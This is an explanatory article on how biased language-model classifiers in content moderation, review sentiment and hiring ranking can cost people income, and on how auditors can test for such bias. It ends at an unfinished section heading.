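# Biased language-model classifiers in content moderation, brand sentiment and career matching: the harms and how to audit for them

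## How a text classifier comes to affect someone's income

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a piece of text. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, marketing firms use them to measure whether people write positively or negatively about a brand, and employers use them to sort job applications. Most classifiers are now built from a language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of writing. A company adapts the model to its own task and uses the output to trigger an action, such as removing a post, moving a restaurant down a list, or leaving an application unread.

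A text classifier can reduce the income of people who will never see it, as in these three invented cases. Joel makes videos about raising children with his husband and lives on the advertising income. Mireille owns a Haitian restaurant and gets most of her orders through a delivery app that scores her customers' reviews. Ikram, a bookkeeper, has applied to a company whose software ranks applicants.

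### From general text to a score

Training happens in two rounds. The first produces a base model, which has learned from general text but has not been trained for a specific task. The classic example is BERT, a Google model that is small and old by today's standards but still the easiest to follow. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in a text at random and had the model predict them from the words on both sides. In "the soup was too ___ to eat", for example, "hot" and "salty" are good guesses. The hidden word is the answer, so nobody has to label the text. The training text came to 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, and the smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model learns grammar and subject matter this way, but also which words usually appear near words such as "gay" or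 "Haitian".

The second round, fine-tuning, needs people. They label examples of the task at hand, for instance several thousand posts as "allowed" or "violating". Developers then put one new layer, the classification layer, on top of the base model. The model condenses each text into a list of 768 numbers, and the new layer multiplies that list by its own weights to get one raw number for each label. With two labels it has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, a tiny addition to 110 million. A function called softmax turns the raw numbers into shares that add up to 1:

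p(label i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the raw number for label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. If the caption of Joel's new video gets 2.0 for "violating" and 0.5 for "allowed", its score for "violating" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. During fine-tuning, the program compares such scores with the human labels and adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to bring the two closer. This was quick even in 2018, when Devlin and colleagues could repeat any result in their paper within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

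Classifiers process reviews the same way, but with different labels. The classifier in *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) gives each text a sentiment score from 0 to 4, and Mireille's delivery app could score every review she gets like this.

It is safer to treat a score of 0.82 as a measure of how strongly Joel's caption resembles the texts that people have labelled "violating", whatever their reasons, than as an 82% chance that he has broken a rule.

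### Embeddings and prompted models

The list of 768 numbers is an embedding, which represents a text as numbers so that a program can compare texts by distance. Hiring software can embed a job advertisement and every résumé, then list first the résumés closest to the advertisement. How meaningful the distances are depends on the model's training, and Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's summary list means little before fine-tuning. In moderation, developers train embeddings for the task. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that move veiled hate speech closer to open hate speech and both away from harmless text.

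A prompted model does not need a second round of training. The company gives a large general model the post and the rules, written in ordinary words, and asks for a label. The company can change the rules by editing a paragraph, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new labelled examples.

Prompted models now do much of the work that fine-tuned classifiers used to do. Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, closes at the end of December 2026. One reason, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, is that AI has advanced and fewer customers want a separate tool. Meta began testing moderation tools built on large language models early in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times,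 reports that AI tools handled half of the company's content review by June and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% by the end of the year.

Replacing a fine-tuned classifier with a model that needs no training does not always improve accuracy. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the methods used in 24 published studies with Jev, a commercial model that needs no training and gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had been trained on the study's own labelled data. The most common cause of failure was that annotators followed a convention that the label's name did not reveal. In one hate speech collection, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own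 group. Jev applied the label by its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

Prompted models compare more favorably with fine-tuned ones on sentiment. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most of them matched or outperformed a fine-tuned BERT-type model on that task. For more specific emotion labels, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) describes the question of which approach is better as still debated, and cites several comparisons in which fine-tuned models did better.

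An auditor should therefore expect both kinds, sometimes in one system. Kath and colleagues describe platforms that run small, fast models on every post and keep large ones for ambiguous cases such as sarcasm, because large models are too slow and expensive to run on everything. The expense is shrinking. Jev's median cost in the 2026 comparison was 5 cents per thousand texts, which would be about $50,000 per billion. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In tests cited in the survey, one model rated the same veiled insult harmful under one prompt and neutral under another, so anyone testing a prompted model has to use the company's real prompt.

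### Thresholds and rankings

Someone has to decide what a system does with a classifier's score. The simplest rule is a threshold, a score above which the system acts. For example, a plug-in for the forum software Discourse sends posts to Perspective, which returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a number the forum's owner has set, the plug-in flags the post or warns its writer. The plug-in's documentation suggests 0.7 as a reasonable lower setting for the model that looks for severe toxicity. The choice of model also affects which posts are flagged. In the documentation's example, the standard model flags an affectionate message containing a swear word, but the severe-toxicity model does not.

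With a threshold of 0.8, the company removes Joel's caption, which scored 0.82. At 0.85, the caption stays up, but so do some posts that break the rules. A higher threshold removes fewer acceptable posts and misses more that break the rules. The company chooses where to set it, regardless of what the model has learned.

Hiring usually works by ranking. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, treat it as choosing a fixed number of candidates from a much larger pool, in order of score. Under such a rule, no score guarantees selection, because the result also depends on who else applied. Suppose 400 people apply and a recruiter opens the top 20 files. Ikram's score of 0.81 may rank her 19th in one pool of applicants and 26th in another. When many applicants have nearly equal scores, a difference of 0.01 can decide whether the recruiter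 opens her file.

In January 2026, job seekers sued Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software. They allege in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc.* that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before a person looks at them. Microsoft and PayPal are among the software's users, according to *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026). Eightfold denies the allegations, and Bloomberg describes the case as pending.

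### What each mistake costs

A classifier can give a text a label it should not have (a false positive) or fail to give it a label it should have (a false negative). Which error causes harm depends on what the label means.

If a false positive labels one of Joel's harmless videos "violating", the video is removed and he loses the advertising income it would have earned. If the system closes his account, he loses his audience as well. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Four months earlier, Meta (2026) had written that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. False negatives also harm Joel, because abuse that the classifier misses stays under his videos, where viewers and sponsors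 can see it.

Mireille's app looks for complaints in her reviews. If it mistakes an enthusiastic review for a complaint, her average drops; if it misses a real complaint, she may not learn that her deliveries arrive cold. One wrong score among 200 hardly matters, and random errors largely cancel out, but errors in the same direction shift the average. Suppose 60 of her 200 reviewers write in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, and the classifier scores each of their reviews one point too low on a scale from 0 to 4. Her average falls by 0.3. If her customers' true average is 3.2 and the app promotes restaurants with an average above 3.0, her measured average of 2.9 takes her off the promoted list.

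In Ikram's case the label is a good thing to have: "suitable". A false negative costs her the interview. So can a false positive for someone else, because the recruiter opens only 20 files and an unsuitable applicant who ranks too high takes up one of them. An audit report that gives a "false positive rate" without saying what counts as positive is close to useless for this reason. (The formulas come with the choice of measure.)

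### Bias, and two kinds of harm

Every classifier makes mistakes, and so do the people it replaces. Meta staff told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI often removes posts it should leave alone. Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts can be true, and neither shows whether the system is biased. Suppose human moderators wrongly remove 100 posts, 10 of them by gay creators, and the new system wrongly removes 87, 30 of them by gay creators. If people post as much as before, the average user's risk of a wrongful removal has fallen, but the risk for gay creators has tripled.

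For an auditor, bias is a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), quoted in *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), define biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate". The auditor's definition omits "unfairly" because a test can establish a difference, but judging it unfair requires an argument about what the system is for and what people are owed. The definition also doesn't specify whether the difference came from the general training text, the labelled examples, the prompt or the threshold.

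Researchers divide the resulting harms into allocational and representational harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines allocational harm as the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. Joel's lost reach, Mireille's lost orders and Ikram's lost interview are examples. Representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists. If the platform tells Joel that a video about his family is "adult content" and restores it ten minutes later, he has still been insulted, even though he has lost almost no money.

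*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) adds a case that does not fit neatly into either category, called quality of service, in which a system works less well for some groups. The lower accuracy on reviews in African American English is an example. Whether it leads to lost income depends on what the app does with the scores.

Claims about income are hard to support. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only 4 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Cyberey and colleagues point out that those four studied gender bias in guessing people's occupations, in a set-up very different from how employers allocate jobs.

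### Three grades of evidence

Findings about biased classifiers differ in how near they come to a person's income, and it helps to grade them.

1. **Bias measured in a model.** A tester runs texts through a model outside any business and finds that it treats groups differently. Joel's caption might score 0.82 with "my husband" in it and 0.40 when the writer is a woman. Nobody has lost anything at this point.
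2. **Bias measured in a product in use.** The tester examines the live system, including the company's own prompt, threshold and human checks, and finds a difference in what it does: more removals for one group, or fewer places near the top.
3. **Loss shown to have reached people.** Evidence ties a loss of money, work or reach to the system's decisions, for people or businesses that one can identify. Only this is documented harm. A loss that someone infers from a model's behaviour or from argument is hypothesised harm, however plausible the inference.

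A biased score may not change a decision if it stays on the same side of the threshold, but even a small difference in scores may matter a great deal in a ranking. Cyberey and colleagues had ten language models score résumés under names suggesting different genders and ethnic groups, then simulated who would be selected. The gap between two groups' average scores had almost no correlation (0.13) with the gap in their selection rates. When the same models graded essays, the correlation was 0.89, probably because those scores were more evenly spread. The models are from 2023 and 2024, but newer models do not remove the problem because it comes from how ranking works.

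A real loss is also not necessarily evidence of bias. Meta mistakenly deleted users' accounts, but an auditor needs the rate of wrongful deletions in each group, not just a list of victims, to tell whether one group was affected more often than another. The job seekers suing Eightfold claim that the company compiled reports on applicants without the disclosures that US credit-reporting law requires, so they could win without showing that its rankings treat groups differently.

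## Which model to test: the base model or the fine-tuned classifier

Suppose Joel complains that the platform flags his captions more often than those of straight parents, and the platform hires an auditor. The auditor could test the base model or the classifier that the platform made from it. The base model is easier to test, but the result is a poor guide to what a fine-tuned classifier will do with Joel's captions. Many base models are free to download, and researchers have published ready-made bias tests for them. One result would also seem to cover every product built on the same model, but it is a better guide to prompted models than to fine-tuned ones, because prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

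### Where bias enters

Joel's caption scored 0.82 for "violating". If that is too high, the error could have several causes. The base model may have learned from general text in which "gay" often appears in insults. The platform's annotators may have marked harmless posts about gay families as violations. Even if every label is correct, most of the training examples that mention gay people may be abusive, so the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. In a prompted model, the wording of the rules can have a similar effect.

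Changing the removal threshold can change how unequal the outcomes are, even though the classifier's scores stay the same. Suppose the classifier scores 1,000 harmless captions by gay parents and 1,000 by straight parents. Of these, 60 by gay parents and 20 by straight parents score above 0.8, but only 6 and 5 score above 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would then reduce gay parents' risk of a wrongful removal from three times that of straight parents to 1.2 times. A test of the base model cannot detect this, because the base model has no threshold and no "violating" label.

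### Annotators' labels

In 2019 Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, though the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce a study of the labels used to train such classifiers. The study examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use for training, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, both labelled by paid online workers. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher this estimate, the more often workers had labelled the tweet "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

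These correlations do not prove that the workers were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its tweets in African American English may really have been ruder than average. An experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by holding the tweets constant. New workers rated 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the text, while others were also told about the dialect or the writer's likely race. Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% for workers told about the dialect and to 30.1% for workers asked to consider the writer's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the authors acknowledge, and three quarters of the workers were white. Still, many of the labels evidently depended on what the annotator knew about the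 writer.

Classifiers trained on the two collections reproduced the pattern. The first classifier applied the label "offensive" to 46.3% of the African American English tweets that the original workers had not called offensive, against 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white users. For the second classifier, which labelled tweets abusive, the corresponding error rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. In a further test, which still measured bias only in a model, Sap and colleagues ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It was 1.5 times as likely to call Black authors' tweets offensive.

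The classifiers were of an older type than BERT, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about a 2026 product. But the labels would be just as skewed if a company used them to fine-tune a newer model.

Biased labels would also distort an audit that used them as the answer key. If an annotator wrongly marks a harmless tweet "offensive" and the classifier agrees, the audit counts the classifier's error as a correct decision. The auditor therefore needs people who know the dialect to label the test texts afresh.

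### Testing the bias transfer hypothesis

The bias transfer hypothesis is the theory that social biases a model absorbs in general training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If it held strongly, an auditor could test a base model once and apply the result to every classifier made from it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT but trained on more text, for two tasks.

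In the first task, the classifier had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options, based on an online biography with the pronouns removed. The measure was the true positive rate for biographies that had used "she" divided by the rate for those that had used "he". For surgeons, the true positive rate is the share of surgeons' biographies that the classifier labels correctly. A ratio below 1 means that the classifier misses a larger share of the "she" biographies.

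In the second task, the classifier had to find toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the authors looked at 50 identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a group, and at the false positive rate for comments containing each one:

false positive rate = harmless comments flagged / all harmless comments

The paper compared each term's rate with the rate for all comments. Anyone who reuses the method should use the standard definition of the rate, because the formula printed in the paper does not match its text. The formula gives the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses.

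The base model does not classify biographies or comments, so it needed separate tests. The occupation test measured how much more probability the model gave to "she" than to "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". The identity-term test measured how negative the model's 20 most likely words were for completing sentences such as "a gay person is ___".

They then altered the base model before fine-tuning it. In some versions they added random noise to its word embeddings. For the biographies they also tried a debiasing method that estimates the direction in the embeddings corresponding to gender and subtracts it. In the most drastic version, they skipped general training and fine-tuned a model that started from random parameters.

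The classifiers' biases barely changed. Across the 28 occupations, the biases of the classifier without general training had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary classifier, where 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

The correlation was lower for the Wikipedia comments, at 0.64. Adding noise or skipping general training reduced the typical bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. This comparison is also less informative, because skipping general training cut the classifier's accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, and a company would be unlikely to use such an inaccurate classifier.

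### What explained the classifiers' biases

Even so, base models and classifiers did tend to be biased against the same groups. The authors suspected a common cause, since web text and the fine-tuning examples come from the same culture. They checked with a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

log(classifier's bias) = β₀ + β₁ × (base model's bias) + β₂ × (imbalance in the fine-tuning data) + controls

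For the biographies, the imbalance is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she". For the comments, it is the share of toxic comments among those that mention a group. A 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. An increase of one standard deviation in the base model's negative associations with the group, which the paper calls large, was associated with an increase of only 3.7%. The gap was wider for the biographies, where 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation raised the ratio of true positive rates by 6.5%, while a large cut in the base model's bias raised it by 0.5%.

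These changes are in different units, so it also helps to compare how much of the variation each factor explains. In the unaltered model, the base model's bias alone explained about 3% of the variation between occupations and 7% of the variation between identity terms. Adding the imbalance in the fine-tuning data raised these figures to 50% and 29%. The fine-tuning data clearly matter more, but most of the variation between identity terms remains unexplained.

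Balancing the fine-tuning examples did not remove the bias. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had as many "she" as "he" texts, and the resulting biases had a correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. They then removed every comment that mentioned an identity term. The pattern of bias persisted in the ordinary model (a correlation of 0.93) but disappeared in the model without general training (0.09). The ordinary model rated the word "gay" toxic even on its own. Steed and colleagues suspect that it learned this from insults on the web and would do the same even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

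So base models do pass on some prejudice, even though altering them before fine-tuning had little effect. The conference slides recommend choosing data carefully for both pre-training and fine-tuning.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, also found that changing the base model before fine-tuning has minimal effect. But it found that even slight changes in which words occur together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect, so the failure of rebalancing may not extend to every task.

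A test of base models can even give worse scores to those that make the better classifiers. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained twelve BERT models in four sizes on Wikipedia, web pages or both. The larger base models tended to put more negative words into sentences about the 50 groups. Once fine-tuned to detect toxicity, however, the larger models had lower false positive rates and smaller differences between groups.

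Fine-tuning also changed which groups were most affected. "Elderly", "deaf" and "Muslim" stood out most often in the base models, while "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" stood out most often in the classifiers, regardless of their size or training text. The models were small and only briefly trained, so the trend with size may not continue in today's much larger models.

### Evidence that bias carries over

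In other experiments, the base model played a bigger role. Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, isolated the base model's contribution with a method called LABDet. They froze BERT's parameters and trained a small sentiment classifier on its embeddings. The training sentences, such as "This experience is making me feel happy", mentioned no nationality, so the classifier could not learn anything about nationality from the labelled examples.

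The paper then tested 30 nationalities in neutral sentences such as "This ___ person is neutral" and compared each score with that of the same sentence without a nationality. "Syrian" lowered the score by 0.20 on average and "Brazilian" raised it by 0.40. The paper also measured how positive the sentences about each nationality were in the books and Wikipedia articles that BERT had learned from. The two measures had a correlation of 0.59, which means the tone of the general text accounts for roughly a third of the differences in score. Models for other languages ranked nationalities differently. For example, a Turkish model scored Turks above Greeks and a Dutch model did the reverse.

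Mireille's auditor cannot assume that a bias against Haitian restaurants has the same origin. Köksal and colleagues avoided real reviews because these can link a nationality to a bad meal, as in the Yelp review that begins "Worst mexican ever". If the classifier in Mireille's app was fine-tuned on such reviews, it could have learned to rate a cuisine lower from the labelled examples alone.

Some bias from general text also survives ordinary fine-tuning. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave copies of RoBERTa extra general training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then fine-tuned all of them on the same hate speech examples. Overall performance was nearly equal, but scores varied with the group targeted. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 86.2 on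 hate speech against white people, while the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. The copies differed only in their extra general training, so it probably caused these differences, though they are small.

In newer models too, debiasing reduces bias less in the classifier than in the base model. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three models to give balanced answers to questions such as whether women or men have more trouble repaying loans. In Llama 3.1, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models to make predictions about people from short descriptions. Fairness between men and women improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, but the gains were often modest. On an employment dataset, Llama's gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions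 fell only from 0.051 to 0.045. On a credit dataset, the gap more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118.

Bias carries over most strongly in prompted models. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested four models on 3,160 sentences that each contained two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded which occupation the model matched with the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, once by letting the model continue the text and once with a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but fell as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The link may therefore be only moderate for Joel and Mireille.

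A high correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bias. In sentences with only one correct reading, prompting cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.7% to 7.3%, although its overall correlation was 0.98. An auditor who tested only the unprompted model would have learned which occupations it treated as male but overestimated the prompted model's bias in those sentences almost fourfold.

### Why the results differ

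Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and gives it new evidence about each group, while prompting does neither. This difference alone would make bias carry over from the base model more strongly in the Apple study, which used prompting, than in the work of Steed and colleagues, which used fine-tuning.

The two studies also measured bias differently. Steed and colleagues compared a base model's word choices with a classifier's error rates, and two such different measures might agree poorly even if the underlying bias were the same. Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure throughout, which makes their comparison easier to interpret. But they also used the same sentences before and after prompting, so a close match is less surprising than it would be between a general bias test and a real moderation task. They didn't test moderation or hiring, and they don't claim that one bias causes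 the other.

The base model seems to matter most where the labelled examples contain little information about a group, which would explain most of the results. LABDet's training sentences contained no information about nationality, so differences could only come from BERT. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment with an identity term, the associations from general training remained. But if a platform has thousands of labelled comments about gay people, the classifier can learn from them, which could reduce or increase its bias.

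Rewording the question can also help show where a bias came from. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares the open model Olmo-3-7B before and after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. Biases that persisted when the question was reworded were more often inherited from general training, while those that depended on the wording more often came from fine-tuning. This is a tendency, so it can suggest where to look for the cause of a particular bias but cannot establish it.

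### What the auditor should test

The main test should cover the system that makes the decision. For Joel, this means the fine-tuned classifier with the platform's threshold, or the prompted model with the platform's full prompt. Even if the base model's supplier reports that the model passed a bias test, the auditor still has to test the classifier. Likewise, a failed test of the base model does not show that Joel's captions are at risk.

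Testing the base model is still useful in a few situations. If Ikram's prospective employer ranks résumés by embeddings from a model that it has not trained further, the base model is most of the product, so the auditor should test those embeddings on real rankings. A company that has not yet collected labelled examples can use base-model tests to compare candidate models, as long as it also tests the finished classifier. If the labelled examples hardly mention a group, as may be true of Haitian restaurants, a bad base-model result for that group is a reason to write more test texts about the group.

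If the auditor finds a difference and the company wants to know why, the auditor can also, with the company's help, fine-tune a second base model on the same examples. If Joel's captions still score too high, the most likely causes are the labels or the choice of examples. The auditor can then check the examples that mention gay people by counting how many are labeled "violating" and asking new annotators to relabel a sample. If the difference disappears with the second base model, the first one probably contributed to it.

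## Writing the test texts

An auditor who has access to the system that makes the decisions still needs texts to put through it. The basic tool is the paired test, which uses two texts that differ only in a sign of group membership. A gap between their scores then points to that sign. Good pairs are hard to write, though, and pairs cannot reveal every kind of error. Auditors use five kinds of text:

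| Kind of test text | Example |
|---|---|
| Template with a swapped word | "My husband has two children." / "My wife has two children." |
| Swap in a real text | One of Joel's published captions, with "husband" changed to "wife" |
| Functional test suite | "I hate gay people", "I don't hate gay people" and many other short cases, each with a known right answer |
| Same content in two dialects | A review of Mireille's restaurant in African American English and in Standard American English |
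| Real posts with community labels | Captions by gay parents, which other gay parents have labelled harmless or abusive |

### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven templates for a test set called the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Seven had blanks for a person and an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was ___". The other four had a blank only for a person, as in "I saw ___ in the market". They filled the person blank with one of 40 first names common among African Americans or European Americans, or one of 20 phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter". They used 20 emotion words in each of the seven templates that had a blank for one, which made 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences in total.

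In one competition, 50 teams built systems to rate the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The systems also rated these sentences, but the teams did not know what the extra sentences were for. Of the 36 entries that rated how positive a text was, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names and 4 to sentences with African American names. The typical gap was only about 0.01, which would be 0.04 of a point on Mireille's scale from 0 to 4. Swapping a male word for a female one could make a larger difference, moving a score by as much as 0.34.

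Templates give the auditor tight control, and the corpus is still often used to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). But few customers write sentences like these. The sentences also mention a person by name, whereas Mireille needs to know how the app treats reviews by certain people or about a certain cuisine. The size of the gap may also differ in real reviews, because gender gaps tended to be larger in the sentences without emotion words, where the system had few other cues.

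A bad system can also pass. Most of the entries that showed no significant bias were poor at rating real tweets.

### Swaps in real texts

Changing a word in a real caption keeps the slang, spelling and subject matter that templates lack, but the new word can change more than the group being mentioned. Dev and colleagues discuss a hateful sentence about terrorism in which a tester replaces "Muslim" with "Jew". The original draws on a stereotype that American readers know and the altered version does not, so different classifier scores for the two may be correct.

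Some of Joel's captions cannot be swapped. "Ten years ago the law finally let me marry my husband" makes no sense with "wife" in place of "husband". The auditor has to leave such captions out of the paired test, but they are the posts most specific to gay families, so they need a separate test that does not use pairs.

### Functional test suites

A functional test suite checks a classifier's abilities one by one, as engineers test other software. To build *HateCheck*, a suite for hate speech, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29 of 59 candidate abilities, leaving out those, such as handling humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", that resemble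 hateful ones.

Five trained annotators read each of the 3,901 draft cases. A case was removed if fewer than four of them agreed with its intended label. All other cases from the same template were also removed, so that every group kept the same number of cases. This left 3,728 cases.

In December 2020 Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It was right about 3.8% of sentences that negated hate and 15.6% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. Its overall accuracy of 76.6% would not have revealed how often it misclassified harmless texts.

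The suite also repeats the same sentences for seven groups. A BERT classifier fine-tuned on tweets correctly classified 34.9% of the cases that mentioned women and 69% to 74% of those that mentioned the other six groups. A commercial product called SiftNinja looked much fairer, with 23% to 28% accuracy for every group, but only because it labelled almost everything harmless. These figures combine hateful and harmless cases. Joel's auditor should score the two kinds separately, because a missed insult and a wrongly flagged caption cause different harms.

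Passing a test in the suite rules out one specific weakness but shows little else about the classifier. The test cases are single sentences or short texts in English, without the surrounding video or conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

Ready-made tests are also a weak basis for choosing between suppliers. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten such tests to ten models. The tests detected bias but produced different rankings of the models.

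### The same content in two dialects

A dialect affects grammar and spelling throughout a text, so changing a single word cannot imitate it. Linguists study reactions to dialect with the matched guise technique. In the classic version, described in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), a bilingual speaker reads one text in two languages and listeners describe the speaker's character.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says ___ tends to be", and recorded the probability the model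 assigned to various next words.

For jobs, they measured how strongly a model linked each occupation with the dialect:

association = average over all pairs of log [P(job | African American English version) / P(job | standard version)]

A negative number means that the job is less probable after the African American English version. The average across 84 occupations was −0.046, which corresponds to a probability about 4.5% lower. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with the dialect, and cook, soldier and guard were among the most. A job's association with the dialect explained 19% of the variation in occupational prestige.

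Tests with identity terms would have missed this bias. When the prompt named Black people, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all positive, but the adjectives most strongly associated with writers of African American English were all negative. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

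The study measured bias in twelve model versions, now old, which linked people to jobs from a tweet, with no résumé or employer involved. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets by Black and white users and got broadly the same results. Unrelated texts are more realistic, since two applicants rarely write the same thing, but a gap in the results may come from the topic instead of the dialect.

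Translation can also change how formal or complex a text is. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, with various signs of the user's race. Dialect changed the advice most in OLMo 2, but when asked to guess the user's race from dialect, that model never answered "Black". It may have been reacting to the grammar alone. Mireille's average would fall just as far whether the model reacted to race or to grammar, but the company would need to fix a different problem in each case.

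The result can also depend on whether the model rates both versions at once. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured bias as an effect size, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the standard versions even when it rated the tweets separately, and the average effect size was 52% larger when it rated them side by side.

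The other two models mostly changed in the same direction, but further versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. The study also measured opinions about tweets, not decisions about people. Still, its results are a good reason to present texts the way the product does. Mireille's app scores each review alone, so her auditor should test them one at a time. If a hiring tool compares applicants in one prompt, an audit that scores them separately could understate its bias.

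### Real posts labelled by the community

Real posts by members of a group contain expressions that an outside auditor would not think to test, such as slurs the group has reclaimed. Members can also judge better than an outsider which uses are harmless. With a collection of real posts, an auditor can estimate how often the classifier makes mistakes on the group's own writing, which is not possible with invented sentences.

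A test on real posts cannot easily show why a classifier makes more errors for one group than for another. If the platform wrongly flags more posts by gay parents than by straight parents, the reason may be that the two groups write about different things. If the platform supplies only posts that are still online, the sample leaves out the posts the platform removed, and the error rate will look too low.

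Labels from community members are also imperfect. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier test set of real posts, some with reclaimed slurs, that annotators disagreed about substantially. An auditor should have several community members label each post and should report how often they disagreed.

### What a name signals

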